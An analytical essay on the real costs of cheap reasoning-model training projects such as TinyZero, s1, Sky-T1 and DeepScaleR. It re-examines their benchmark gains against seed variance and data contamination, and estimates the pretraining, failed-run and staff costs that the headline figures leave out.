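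Wang and colleagues tested 17 checkpoints of their best run, once each. The model solved 13 AIME 2024 problems at step 450, 6 at step 500, and 12 at step 550. Its mathematical ability is unlikely to have halved within 50 steps and recovered in the next 50. The standard deviation of the scores across all 17 checkpoints is about 7 points, not much more than changing the seed alone can produce.

They chose step 450 for its average over six tests, which is better than relying on AIME alone, but three of the six have only 30 or 40 problems. Their starting score also came from a single run, and it was low. The table compares that run with the ten-run average that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same starting model, and with the average of Tina's 17 checkpoints:

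| Test | Start, Tina's single run | Start, ten-run average | Tina, step 450 | Tina, average of 17 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 43.3 | 32.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 26.7 | 22.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 71.8 |

AMC 2023 is a set of 40 easier competition problems. The last column includes checkpoints from before and after the supposed peak, and the two groups' test setups differed somewhat, so this is only a rough check. Still, it suggests the run improved the model by about 4 points on AIME 2024 and hardly at all on the other two tests. Wang and colleagues proposed that LoRA works so quickly because it teaches the model a format for reasoning while preserving its knowledge. They may be right, but part of their evidence is the timing of the best checkpoints, which may largely be chance.

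One pass through all six of Tina's tests cost about $1. More careful testing, with ten passes for each of the 17 checkpoints, would have cost about $170, twelve times as much as training the model.

### The scores measured again

Hochlehnert and colleagues examined how much of the reported progress in mathematical reasoning was real. They ran nine models with 20 different seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One Open-RS model's score on AIME 2024 also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware.

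They then retested published models under the same conditions, with one rented A100, the same software, suitable settings for each model, and a limit of about 32,000 tokens for all the models discussed here. They averaged ten runs for AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later repeated some of the measurements with 32 runs. Their results, in percent:

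| Model | AIME 2024, as published | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | – | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | – | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 38.5 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
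| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 ± 4.3 | – | 27.0 ± 3.7 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between single runs. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise (√10 ≈ 3.2).

Open-RS3's 18-point gain shrank to 1 point, well within the margin of error. Dang and Ngo had compared a score of exactly 14 problems out of 30, apparently from one run, with a starting score that Luo and colleagues had averaged over many runs. Tu and colleagues describe such mismatches, in the number of attempts or the test settings, as a common reason gains from RL look larger than they are.

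When Wang and colleagues retested Open-RS3 for their own paper, they got 43.3%, which is close to the published score and doesn't quite fit the averages from repeated runs. A second independent run would be unlikely to score that high by luck. But they used the same testing software as Dang and Ngo, perhaps with the same default seed, so the two runs may not have been independent. The averages, taken over 10 and 32 runs, are much better evidence, and they agree with each other.

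DeepScaleR's gain is real, though smaller than reported. It beat the starting model by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, both more than three times the standard error, and by about 3 points on MATH500. Its AIME 2024 score was 37.0%, down from the published 43.1%. Differences in the test setup and the choice of the best checkpoint are the likelier causes. The seed alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since Luo and colleagues had already averaged 16 answers per problem.

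Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR showed robust improvement among the RL models built on this download. That seems slightly harsh on FastCuRL, which Song and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR's problems. It scores close to DeepScaleR on most tests and took about 860 steps on 8 GPUs, instead of 1,750 on up to 32. NVIDIA also reran the recipe in *GRPO on DeepScaler*, a guide to its training software, where the three stages take 580 steps on 8 H100s. The guide reports a score above "OpenAI O1's" on AIME 2024. This almost certainly means o1-preview, because the full o1 scored over 74%. DeepScaleR's method therefore seems to work for other groups, and probably for less than $4,500.

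### Memorized problems and repeated attempts

Some of these scores are also suspect because the Qwen models had probably seen many MATH500 problems during pretraining. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of a test problem and checked whether they could produce the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger relative of the model DeepSeek's download was built on, answered 58% of the MATH500 problems correctly but none from AIME 2025. A small Llama model answered 2.8% of the MATH500 problems correctly.

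This makes MATH500 a poor test of reasoning for all three projects. AIME 2025 is better, because the exam took place after DeepSeek had released the starting model. DeepScaleR's gain holds up there, which is good evidence that the model didn't merely recall old problems. (Hochlehnert and colleagues treat the general drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 as a sign of overfitting by RL models. But DeepScaleR dropped by 6.7 points and the starting model by 6.4, so the newer problems may simply be harder.)

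DeepScaleR's training mostly made the model more reliable and added few new abilities. In a separate comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR led the starting model by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 when each had one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points when one success in ten attempts was enough. On AIME 2025, the lead was 4.4 points with one attempt and 2.2 with ten. The $4,500 therefore bought a model that is more useful to anyone who wants one answer, because it more often solves on the first attempt problems that the free starting model could already solve within ten.

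By contrast, SFT on traces from R1, a stronger model, enabled the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 to solve problems that its base model rarely or never solved. It scored 5.7 points higher than the base model with one attempt per problem and 13.5 points higher with ten.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that RL of this kind can be very cheap because it changes so little. It examined RL-trained models token by token and found that the useful changes occur at a small number of points where the base model is uncertain, and that training moves the model toward tokens it already favored there. A method that trains only at those points, using the base model's own answers and no RL, matched or exceeded RL-trained models on mathematics tests with orders of magnitude less computation.

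## What the pretrained base models contributed

If cheap RL mostly moves a model toward tokens it already favored, most of the model's ability probably came from pretraining. All of the cheap projects started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models or a descendant of one, and none of them paid for that pretraining.

### Pricing the free download

The same rule applies here as for V3, about 6 operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, breaks this down into 2 for processing the token and 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, lists 32.5 billion parameters for Qwen2.5-32B, and the team reports 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data for the Qwen2.5 series. That gives

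6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 7% more than DeepSeek needed for V3.

To convert this to dollars, suppose Alibaba used H100s or H800s, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI puts the typical utilization of large training runs at 30% to 50% of the theoretical maximum. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $4.9 million at 40% utilization (2.4 million GPU-hours) and $6.5 million at 30% (3.3 million GPU-hours). DeepSeek's actual pretraining bill, scaled up by 7%, is between the two at $5.7 million. A reasonable estimate is therefore $5 million to $7 million. It would be 50% higher at $3 an hour, roughly what Lambda charged when NovaSky priced Sky-T1.

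TinyZero's base model has 3.09 billion parameters, according to Qwen, and the same method gives about $460,000 to $620,000.

| Base model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Cost at $2 | Cheap run | Pretraining ÷ cheap run, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.4 to 3.3 million | $4.9 to $6.5 million | Sky-T1, 152 GPU-hours | 16,000 to 21,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.4 to 3.3 million | $4.9 to $6.5 million | s1, 7 GPU-hours | 350,000 to 470,000 |
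| Qwen2.5-3B | 230,000 to 310,000 | $460,000 to $620,000 | TinyZero, about 10 GPU-hours | 23,000 to 31,000 |

The token count is uncertain because 18 trillion is a figure for the whole series. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the smallest model of the previous generation was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while most of the others were trained on 7 trillion. If Qwen2.5-32B was trained on only 12 trillion, its estimated cost falls by a third. The type of chip is also a guess. Epoch AI treats its better-documented estimates of this kind as accurate to within a factor of three, and even a third of the lowest estimate here is $1.6 million.

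Like DeepSeek's figure for V3, the estimate covers only one training run and leaves out experiments. While developing Qwen2, Alibaba's team trained a model on a 12-trillion-token dataset, found no significant improvement over 7 trillion, and used the smaller dataset for its larger models. The team also used earlier Qwen models to write some of the training text. Sky-T1 and s1 started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, and that tuning added to Alibaba's costs.

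The $5 million should not be added to s1's $20 as a marginal cost, because Alibaba had already spent it and every other user of the base model benefits from it too. It does count toward the cost of producing a reasoning model from scratch. Epoch AI made a similar point about R1, and considered a good, cheap base model "most of the difficulty" in getting DeepSeek's RL to work.

To find out how much of the reasoning came from pretraining, someone has to repeat the cheap run on a different base model, because the price doesn't measure this.

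### TinyZero's run on a Llama model

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used TinyZero's code to train Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of about the same size. Both models had 250 steps of identical RL on Countdown, with four attempts at each puzzle, and started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at 30%.

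To find out why, the team had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before any RL. So the self-correction that DeepSeek and TinyZero presented as an "aha moment" was already in TinyZero's base model, and RL made it more frequent. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B, with more than 20 times as many parameters as the small Llama, showed more of these habits but still seldom backtracked.

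Gandhi and colleagues then tested whether the habits caused the improvement. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, fine-tuned Llama on them briefly, and repeated the RL:

- With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.
- With examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers, it did equally well.
- With examples of the same length that contained only filler, it stayed at 30% to 35%.

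This is strong evidence that the habits matter, and it agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that training Sky-T1's base model on wrong traces worked nearly as well as training it on correct ones.

The most interesting experiment for understanding cost used no Countdown examples. The team selected mathematical web pages that contained the four habits, had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite them as questions with worked-out thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on these 8.3 million tokens. After RL, Llama matched Qwen. A control set of the same size and format, but without the habits, helped little.

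Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 8.3 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or under seven minutes on one H100 at 40% utilization. At $3 an hour, that costs about 35 cents. The team also had to run a much larger model to find and rewrite the pages, so the full cost was higher, but it was still tiny compared with pretraining. To catch up on this puzzle, Llama needed a small amount of the right kind of text, not another half a million dollars of pretraining. Qwen's 18 trillion training tokens presumably already included such text.

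Gandhi and colleagues tested two families of models on one puzzle, Countdown. They chose it partly because it requires little mathematical knowledge, so their result concerns search habits rather than knowledge such as algebra, which a model can't learn from 8.3 million tokens.

### Rewards from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a correct answer. They reported that the model's MATH500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were accurate. An earlier version of the abstract, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in a critique, also gives gains of 24.6 points from rewarding wrong answers and 16.4 points from rewarding only the format.

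*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the same training did little for Llama and for OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

It seems that random rewards should have no effect, because the pushes up and down ought to cancel out. Shao and colleagues' explanation is a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. Once an update has changed the probability of a token by more than about 20%, the algorithm ignores further pushes in the same direction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through two cases:

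- A token starts with a probability of 0.5. The limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and they restrain movement in both directions equally.
- A token starts with a probability of 0.85. The limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. Pushes upward always count, while pushes downward stop counting below 0.68.

Random rewards make likely tokens even more likely. If a model's most common way of solving problems is also a good one, its score rises even though the rewards contain no information. Shao and colleagues' main example is that Qwen often reasons by writing computer code, which it doesn't run.

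Part of the gain may not involve reasoning. Chandak and colleagues argue that several RL papers, including this one, reported too low a score for the starting model because they measured it badly. Wu and colleagues found a specific reason, which is that Qwen's base models do much worse when the tester wraps each question in the official chat template, a format they hadn't learned. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL, much of its apparent improvement only brought it up to the score it already had without the template. This objection applies less to Sky-T1 and s1, because they started from an instruction-tuned model that had already learned the format.

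### Problems the models had already seen

Wu and colleagues thought the main reason for Qwen's gains was that it had seen the test problems during pretraining. Tu and colleagues counted correct answers to truncated problems, whereas Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of the text of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly. The results, in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
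|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ability disappears on the last two tests, which came out after Qwen2.5. This pattern is very hard to explain unless the model was exposed to the older tests.

So AIME 2024 scores are also suspect, though less so than MATH500 scores. Wu and colleagues' main tests didn't include the 32-billion-parameter model behind Sky-T1 and s1, but its pretraining data was probably similar, and larger models tend to memorize more. Exposure doesn't explain all of the results, however. When Muennighoff and colleagues retrained s1 on R1's traces, the model solved half of the AIME 2025 problems, which Alibaba could not have included in Qwen2.5's pretraining.

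Wu and colleagues also built a test that no model could have memorized, using a program that generated random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones. The exact answers were often long decimals, so close answers earned partial credit. The model improved steadily when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, quickly made the model worse.

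They concluded that this rules out Qwen's strength in mathematics as the explanation for the random-reward gains. I think that goes too far. The clipping effect they describe depends on how likely the model's tokens are, and Qwen gave its tokens much lower probabilities in long arithmetic than on MATH500.

A model can be confident because it remembers a problem or because it knows the method well, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

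Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter much and report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. In their account, the effect of random rewards depends on how good the model already is. A strong model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce one and do little damage. They also argue that Qwen2.5-Math had not already seen their training problems, because none of the datasets appears among its listed sources. That is weak evidence, since copies could have reached Qwen through ordinary web pages.

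An experiment from October 2026 makes Chen and colleagues' account look incomplete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, one from the end of its main pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one trained on 5 billion more in the next stage. The outcomes differed even though both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so accidental rewards for wrong answers can't explain the difference. Training on those 5 billion tokens would cost about $300 at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization. As in Gandhi and colleagues' Llama experiment, a small amount of late training data changed how the model responded to RL.

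*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The studies do agree that testing a model on a benchmark released before the model can make almost any reward look useful.

### Whether RL extends a model's reach

Even accurate rewards may only make a model better at using what it knows. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance within k attempts is

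1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem 2% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, called pass@256, is 99%. If RL raises its success rate per attempt to 50%, the model becomes far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but its pass@256 barely changes. RL has expanded the range of problems the model can solve only if it now solves some that the base model couldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts.

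Yue and colleagues made this comparison in a 2025 study known as Limit-of-RLVR. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard RL often raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, which it sometimes lowers. DeepScaleR fits this pattern, since its lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 almost disappeared with ten attempts per problem. This is expected because RL learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

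Tu and colleagues describe several replies:

- **Longer training.** In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues ran RL for much longer than usual, with limits on how far the model could drift and periodic resets. They reported solutions that sampling from the base model didn't reach, with the largest gains where the base model had been weakest.
- **Different rewards.** He and colleagues found that GRPO tends to reinforce answers that were already likely. They gave extra reward to unlikely correct answers, and their model then proved more theorems when it had many attempts.
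- **Stricter scoring.** Wen and colleagues counted a success only if the reasoning was valid as well as the answer, and RL's advantage grew.

The argument for stricter scoring is a good one, at least for AIME. Every answer there is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. A base model's pass@256 therefore includes some luck. (Valid-looking steps aren't proof of how a model got its answer either, as Tu and colleagues point out.)

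Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also counts against the strict view that RL adds nothing. After RL with accurate rewards, Qwen scored higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Qwen was already good at short calculations, and RL seems to have taught it to chain them together reliably. Sixteen attempts is a fairly weak test, though, and Llama didn't pass it under the same training.

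*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) accepts that standard RL stalls on problems the model never solves, but argues that presenting training problems in a planned order, or curriculum, can overcome this limit. Tu and colleagues also think RL can broaden a model's abilities, provided the training is long enough, the rewards are well designed and the pretraining covered the subject.

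### How far "activation" explains the low prices

The evidence that RL activated existing abilities is strongest for TinyZero. Its base model already checked its work and backtracked, and the same run on a Llama model produced half the score. The $30 is the price of RL on this Qwen model. Someone who chose Llama-3.2-3B in January 2025 would have paid about the same and might have concluded that the method hardly worked. The debate about longer RL runs doesn't change this, because the evidence that RL creates new abilities comes from longer or specially designed training, while TinyZero's run took 10 GPU-hours and had no such design.

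Activation explains less about the distilled models. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions nearly doubled s1's AIME 2025 score. The source of the traces shouldn't have mattered much if they had only activated an ability that Qwen already had. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found larger gains for the smaller s1.1 model with ten attempts than with one, the opposite of their result for DeepScaleR. R1's traces probably taught the models useful ways of working that they had rarely or never used before, even if the mathematical knowledge came from pretraining.

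Nobody yet knows precisely how much of the models' performance came from Alibaba's pretraining and how much from the traces. Measuring this would require repeating the s1 experiment on several base models with known pretraining data, then testing them on problems published after all of those models were released. Existing evidence does show that the same $30 run can give very different results on two base models of the same size and price, so the base model can't be treated as an interchangeable free input.

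## Failed runs, tuning and staff: the cases compared on one bill

No project counted the pretraining of its base model, and most left out nearly everything else. The table compares the projects on the seven items of the bill. "Disclosed" means a project left the item out of its figure but reported roughly how much work it involved. "Not disclosed" means it reported neither a cost nor a total amount of work.

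| Item | R1, $294,000 | Sky-T1, $450 | TinyZero, $30 | s1, $50 | DeepScaleR, $4,500 | Open-RS, $42 | Tina, $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Teacher traces | Counted | Disclosed | None used | Disclosed | In base model | In base model | In base model |
| Data selection | Not disclosed | Disclosed | None needed | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Reused others' data |
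| Final run | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Other runs | Partly disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Evaluation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Counted |
| Staff | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

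All seven figures are essentially the cost of the final run. DeepSeek's also includes R1-Zero and Tina's includes $1 of testing, but none of the seven projects priced staff time.

TinyZero used no teacher model, but its model learned to solve only one kind of puzzle. The other university projects aimed at a broader ability and depended on a teacher model's reasoning traces, either by training on them directly or by starting from a downloaded model that had been trained on them. Only Tina's team published a total cost for all its experiments.

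For five of the projects, the disclosed work is enough for a rough estimate of the computing and data costs:

| Project | Final run | All disclosed work | Final run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | $450 | $950 to $1,350 | 33% to 47% |
| Open-RS | $42 | $126 | 33% |
| TinyZero | $30 | $240 | 13% |
| Tina | $9 | $526 | 2% |
| s1 | $20 | $2,250 | 1% |

The totals are minimums because they exclude staff, unreported failures and most of the testing. The shares vary so much mainly because the teams wanted to find out different things. Most of the money for s1 and Tina went into comparisons that tested a claim, and those comparisons are more a cost of the paper than of the model.

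### What companies spend outside the final run

The best evidence on how much a final run leaves out comes from companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimated what share of three developers' research computing went into the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI. The calculation is

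share = cost of final runs ÷ all spending on computing for research and development

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they had to publish the second number, which was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over about a year. Denain and Wu had to estimate the first number from the models each company released. They used a release window starting one quarter later than the spending period, because a company pays for computing before it releases the result. They estimated the operations each model took to train, assumed that the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed (less for RL), and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. To see how much these assumptions mattered, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values.

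The error ranges are wide. MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run spending, and the estimate of its cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. The upper figure alone would be 36% of MiniMax's research computing. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the top of the fraction but couldn't remove its experiments from the bottom. For Z.ai, the spending figure covers mostly rented computing and omits chips the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

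OpenAI's share is an older estimate based on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training to $2 billion for research. It guessed the $2 billion by doubling a reported $1 billion, on the assumption that OpenAI was spreading the expense over two years. For the cost of final runs, Epoch assumed that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Those ranges give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, while the estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs together is about $500 million.

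It seems fairly safe to say that final runs are a minority of the spending, since this holds for three companies of very different sizes. The differences between the companies are much less certain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a higher share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu sensibly draw no conclusion from three cases.

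Dividing a university's headline figure by these shares does not reliably give its development cost. For Sky-T1, the result is $2,000 to $4,700, well above the total that its disclosed work supports. For s1's $50, it is $220 to $520, less than a quarter of the $2,250.

The shares don't carry over because companies and university groups spend money differently. A company's final runs include pretraining, while the university groups downloaded pretrained models for free. A company also spends research money on models it never releases and on ideas it may use a year later. And it can test an idea on a small model before it commits millions of dollars to a large one. It's hard to test a $20 run for much less than $20, so a trial can easily cost as much as the final run. Four failed attempts at that cost would reduce the final run's share to a fifth.

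### Staff

The stock-market filings also show what the two Chinese companies spent on staff. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million of its $314 million in expenses on staff in the first nine months of 2025, or 15%. Z.ai spent $72 million of $312 million in the first half of the year, or 23%. For every dollar of research computing, that is 34 cents on staff at MiniMax and 39 cents at Z.ai. (The breakdown also puts MiniMax's research computing at $142 million for those nine months, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for twelve. If their sum is missing a quarter, MiniMax's 22.6% is somewhat too high.)

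None of the university groups published its working hours, but staff would be the largest cost even at a low wage. If a student's time costs $25 an hour, or about $50,000 a year, TinyZero's $30 would pay for 72 minutes of work and Sky-T1's $450 for 18 hours. The s1 paper has ten authors, and just one week of work from each would have cost $10,000, more than four times the estimate for all the disclosed computing and data work.

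The gap would be larger still at company salaries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior research scientists' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ten weeks at $350,000 a year would cost about $67,000.

### The case for the low figure

Someone who wants to repeat the work can reasonably ignore most of these costs, because other people have already paid them. A student deciding in February 2025 whether she could afford to try s1's recipe had to budget about $20 for computing and nothing for the millions Alibaba had already spent.

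It is also hard to say which earlier costs to count. If s1's cost has to include Qwen's pretraining, it should presumably include Gemini's too, along with the research behind both, and there is no obvious way to divide those costs among thousands of users. A rental price has a clear meaning, and anyone can check it by renting the chips.

Researchers priced replications this way before the cheap reasoning models appeared. An appendix to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates what an independent researcher would pay to replicate AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program. It multiplies 12 agents by 32 chips, 1,056 hours and $8 an hour to get $3,244,032, and states that this figure excludes tuning and evaluation. The estimate is clearly not what DeepMind spent on developing AlphaStar.

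The record since 2025 supports the argument. Other people did repeat TinyZero for $30 to $72, and the price of similar runs has kept falling. Chung and Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL in 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that rents for about 65 cents an hour. The run cost $4.71. They estimate that the runs behind six comparable models, which started from the same base model, cost between $54 and $1,077, and their model's average score over six mathematics tests is slightly above the average of the six. (It is a weak model by current standards, with 12.5% on AIME 2025.)

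Companies also build on work that others have paid for. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used the Chinese model Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

Marginal cost, which is low, is the right figure for repeating a published recipe but not for three more ambitious goals.

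PocketRL's headline figure of $4.71 leaves out the cost of developing the method. An AI agent found the method after Chung and Du gave it the goal of training a competitive model on a single GPU, and they don't state how much that search cost. They then trained seven combinations of model and method three times each. At their own prices, those 21 runs cost about $300, 64 times the headline figure, not counting the smaller experiments.

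In another field, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) puts the full cost of a month's work on a public leaderboard at $7,703. The first $1,220 or so brought 56% of the improvement, at $170 per hundredth of a point. After that, each hundredth cost $1,080.

Copying doesn't remove the need to experiment. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from published work and from other companies' models, but Epoch AI points out that they still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. A group that wants to build a better model than every free teacher can't do that with those teachers' traces alone. It also has to run its own experiments and pay for the ones that fail.

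**Subjects other than mathematics.** Training a model to reason about mathematics is unusually cheap because the subject has large public collections of problems, free reasoning traces and answers that a program can check. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes what MiniMax had to build for other subjects. For software repairs, the team turned public code projects into several thousand test environments that could run the model's changes. For questions that no simple rule can grade, it trained a second model to grade the answers and tested it on examples annotated by people. The grading model favored long answers even when they were no better. Attempts to correct this beforehand often failed, so the team watched for the bias during training and recalibrated the grading model whenever it reappeared. A university group entering a new subject would have to pay for some version of this work, which none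 of the headline figures had to cover.

### How later developers stated their costs

MiniMax stated in June 2025 that M1's "full RL training" had cost $534,700 in rent. This is accurate for the RL stage, but MiniMax had first continued pretraining its earlier model on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then run SFT, and it gave no cost for either. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, so the extra pretraining took about 6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% to 40% of the chips' maximum speed, this pretraining would have cost $2.9 million to $3.8 million, five to seven times the published sum.

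The $534,700 also leaves out the work of getting RL to run on M1's unusual design. The team found that the model's rewards weren't growing because its training and answer-generating software calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. They traced the error layer by layer to the last part of the network. They also ran controlled experiments to learn why GRPO worked badly, and compared GRPO's replacement with two other algorithms on Qwen2.5-32B. The $534,700 is about 0.4% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing in roughly the same period.

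In late 2025, the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo put the cost of training VibeThinker-1.5B at less than $8,000, for about 3,900 H800-hours at $2 each. The model scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the original R1. The cost figure covers more than MiniMax's because it includes SFT as well as RL, but it excludes pretraining the Qwen base model and making the training data. Weibo compared it with R1's $294,000 and M1's $535,000 as post-training costs, although the three sums cover different stages.

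The successor's costs are less clear. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of SFT, RL on mathematics, code and science in turn, an extra round to shorten the answers, distillation from the earlier checkpoints, and a last round of RL on following instructions. The model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, noted that Weibo gave no total GPU-hours and no complete cost breakdown this time. Outsiders can't price the traces either, because some of the training data came from "strong teacher models" that the paper doesn't name.

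When Moonshot AI released its reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CNBC, as quoted on Willison's blog, cited an unnamed source for a training cost of $4.6 million. Days later Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, wrote on Reddit that this was "not an official number". Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* that he also said the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". He didn't offer another figure. Without knowing which runs the $4.6 million covers, readers can't compare it with V3's $5.576 million.

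Some small research papers give fuller accounts of their costs. *Follow the Winners* (2026), on an RL method, estimates that reproducing all its experiments would take roughly 6,000 GPU-hours and cost $25,000 to $35,000. *Yahtzee* (2026), on teaching a program the dice game, reports more than 481 logged training runs, about 1,311 GPU-hours and $223 in cloud charges, though some runs used the author's own graphics card. The $7,703 for the virtual cell project covers 2,020 GPU-hours, $3,338 in charges for a DeepSeek model and two monthly AI subscriptions.

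These few cases suggest that disclosure has improved in some academic work but not reliably at companies. Weibo, for example, disclosed less for its second model than for its first. Even the better papers omit salaries. The comparison is a little unfair to companies, because the work for a single paper has a clear beginning and end, while a company's experiments may serve several models at once.

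### What a complete cost statement would contain

Most of the information is easy to collect, since training software already logs each run and cloud providers send bills. A complete statement would include:

1. **The final run**, with the type and number of GPUs, the hours, the hourly price and the date of that price. In November 2026 an H100 of the most common server type cost $2.27 an hour on one rental market and $4.89 from Lambda, according to Chung and Du. Sky-T1's 152 GPU-hours would have cost $345 or $743 at those prices.
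2. **All other runs**, including those that failed or lost a comparison. A company could list the runs it made for this model and give its shared research budget separately, which would meet much of Yang's objection.
3. **The data**, with the number of traces generated as well as the number kept, the teacher's name, and any filtering or grading by other models. Free credits should appear at list price.
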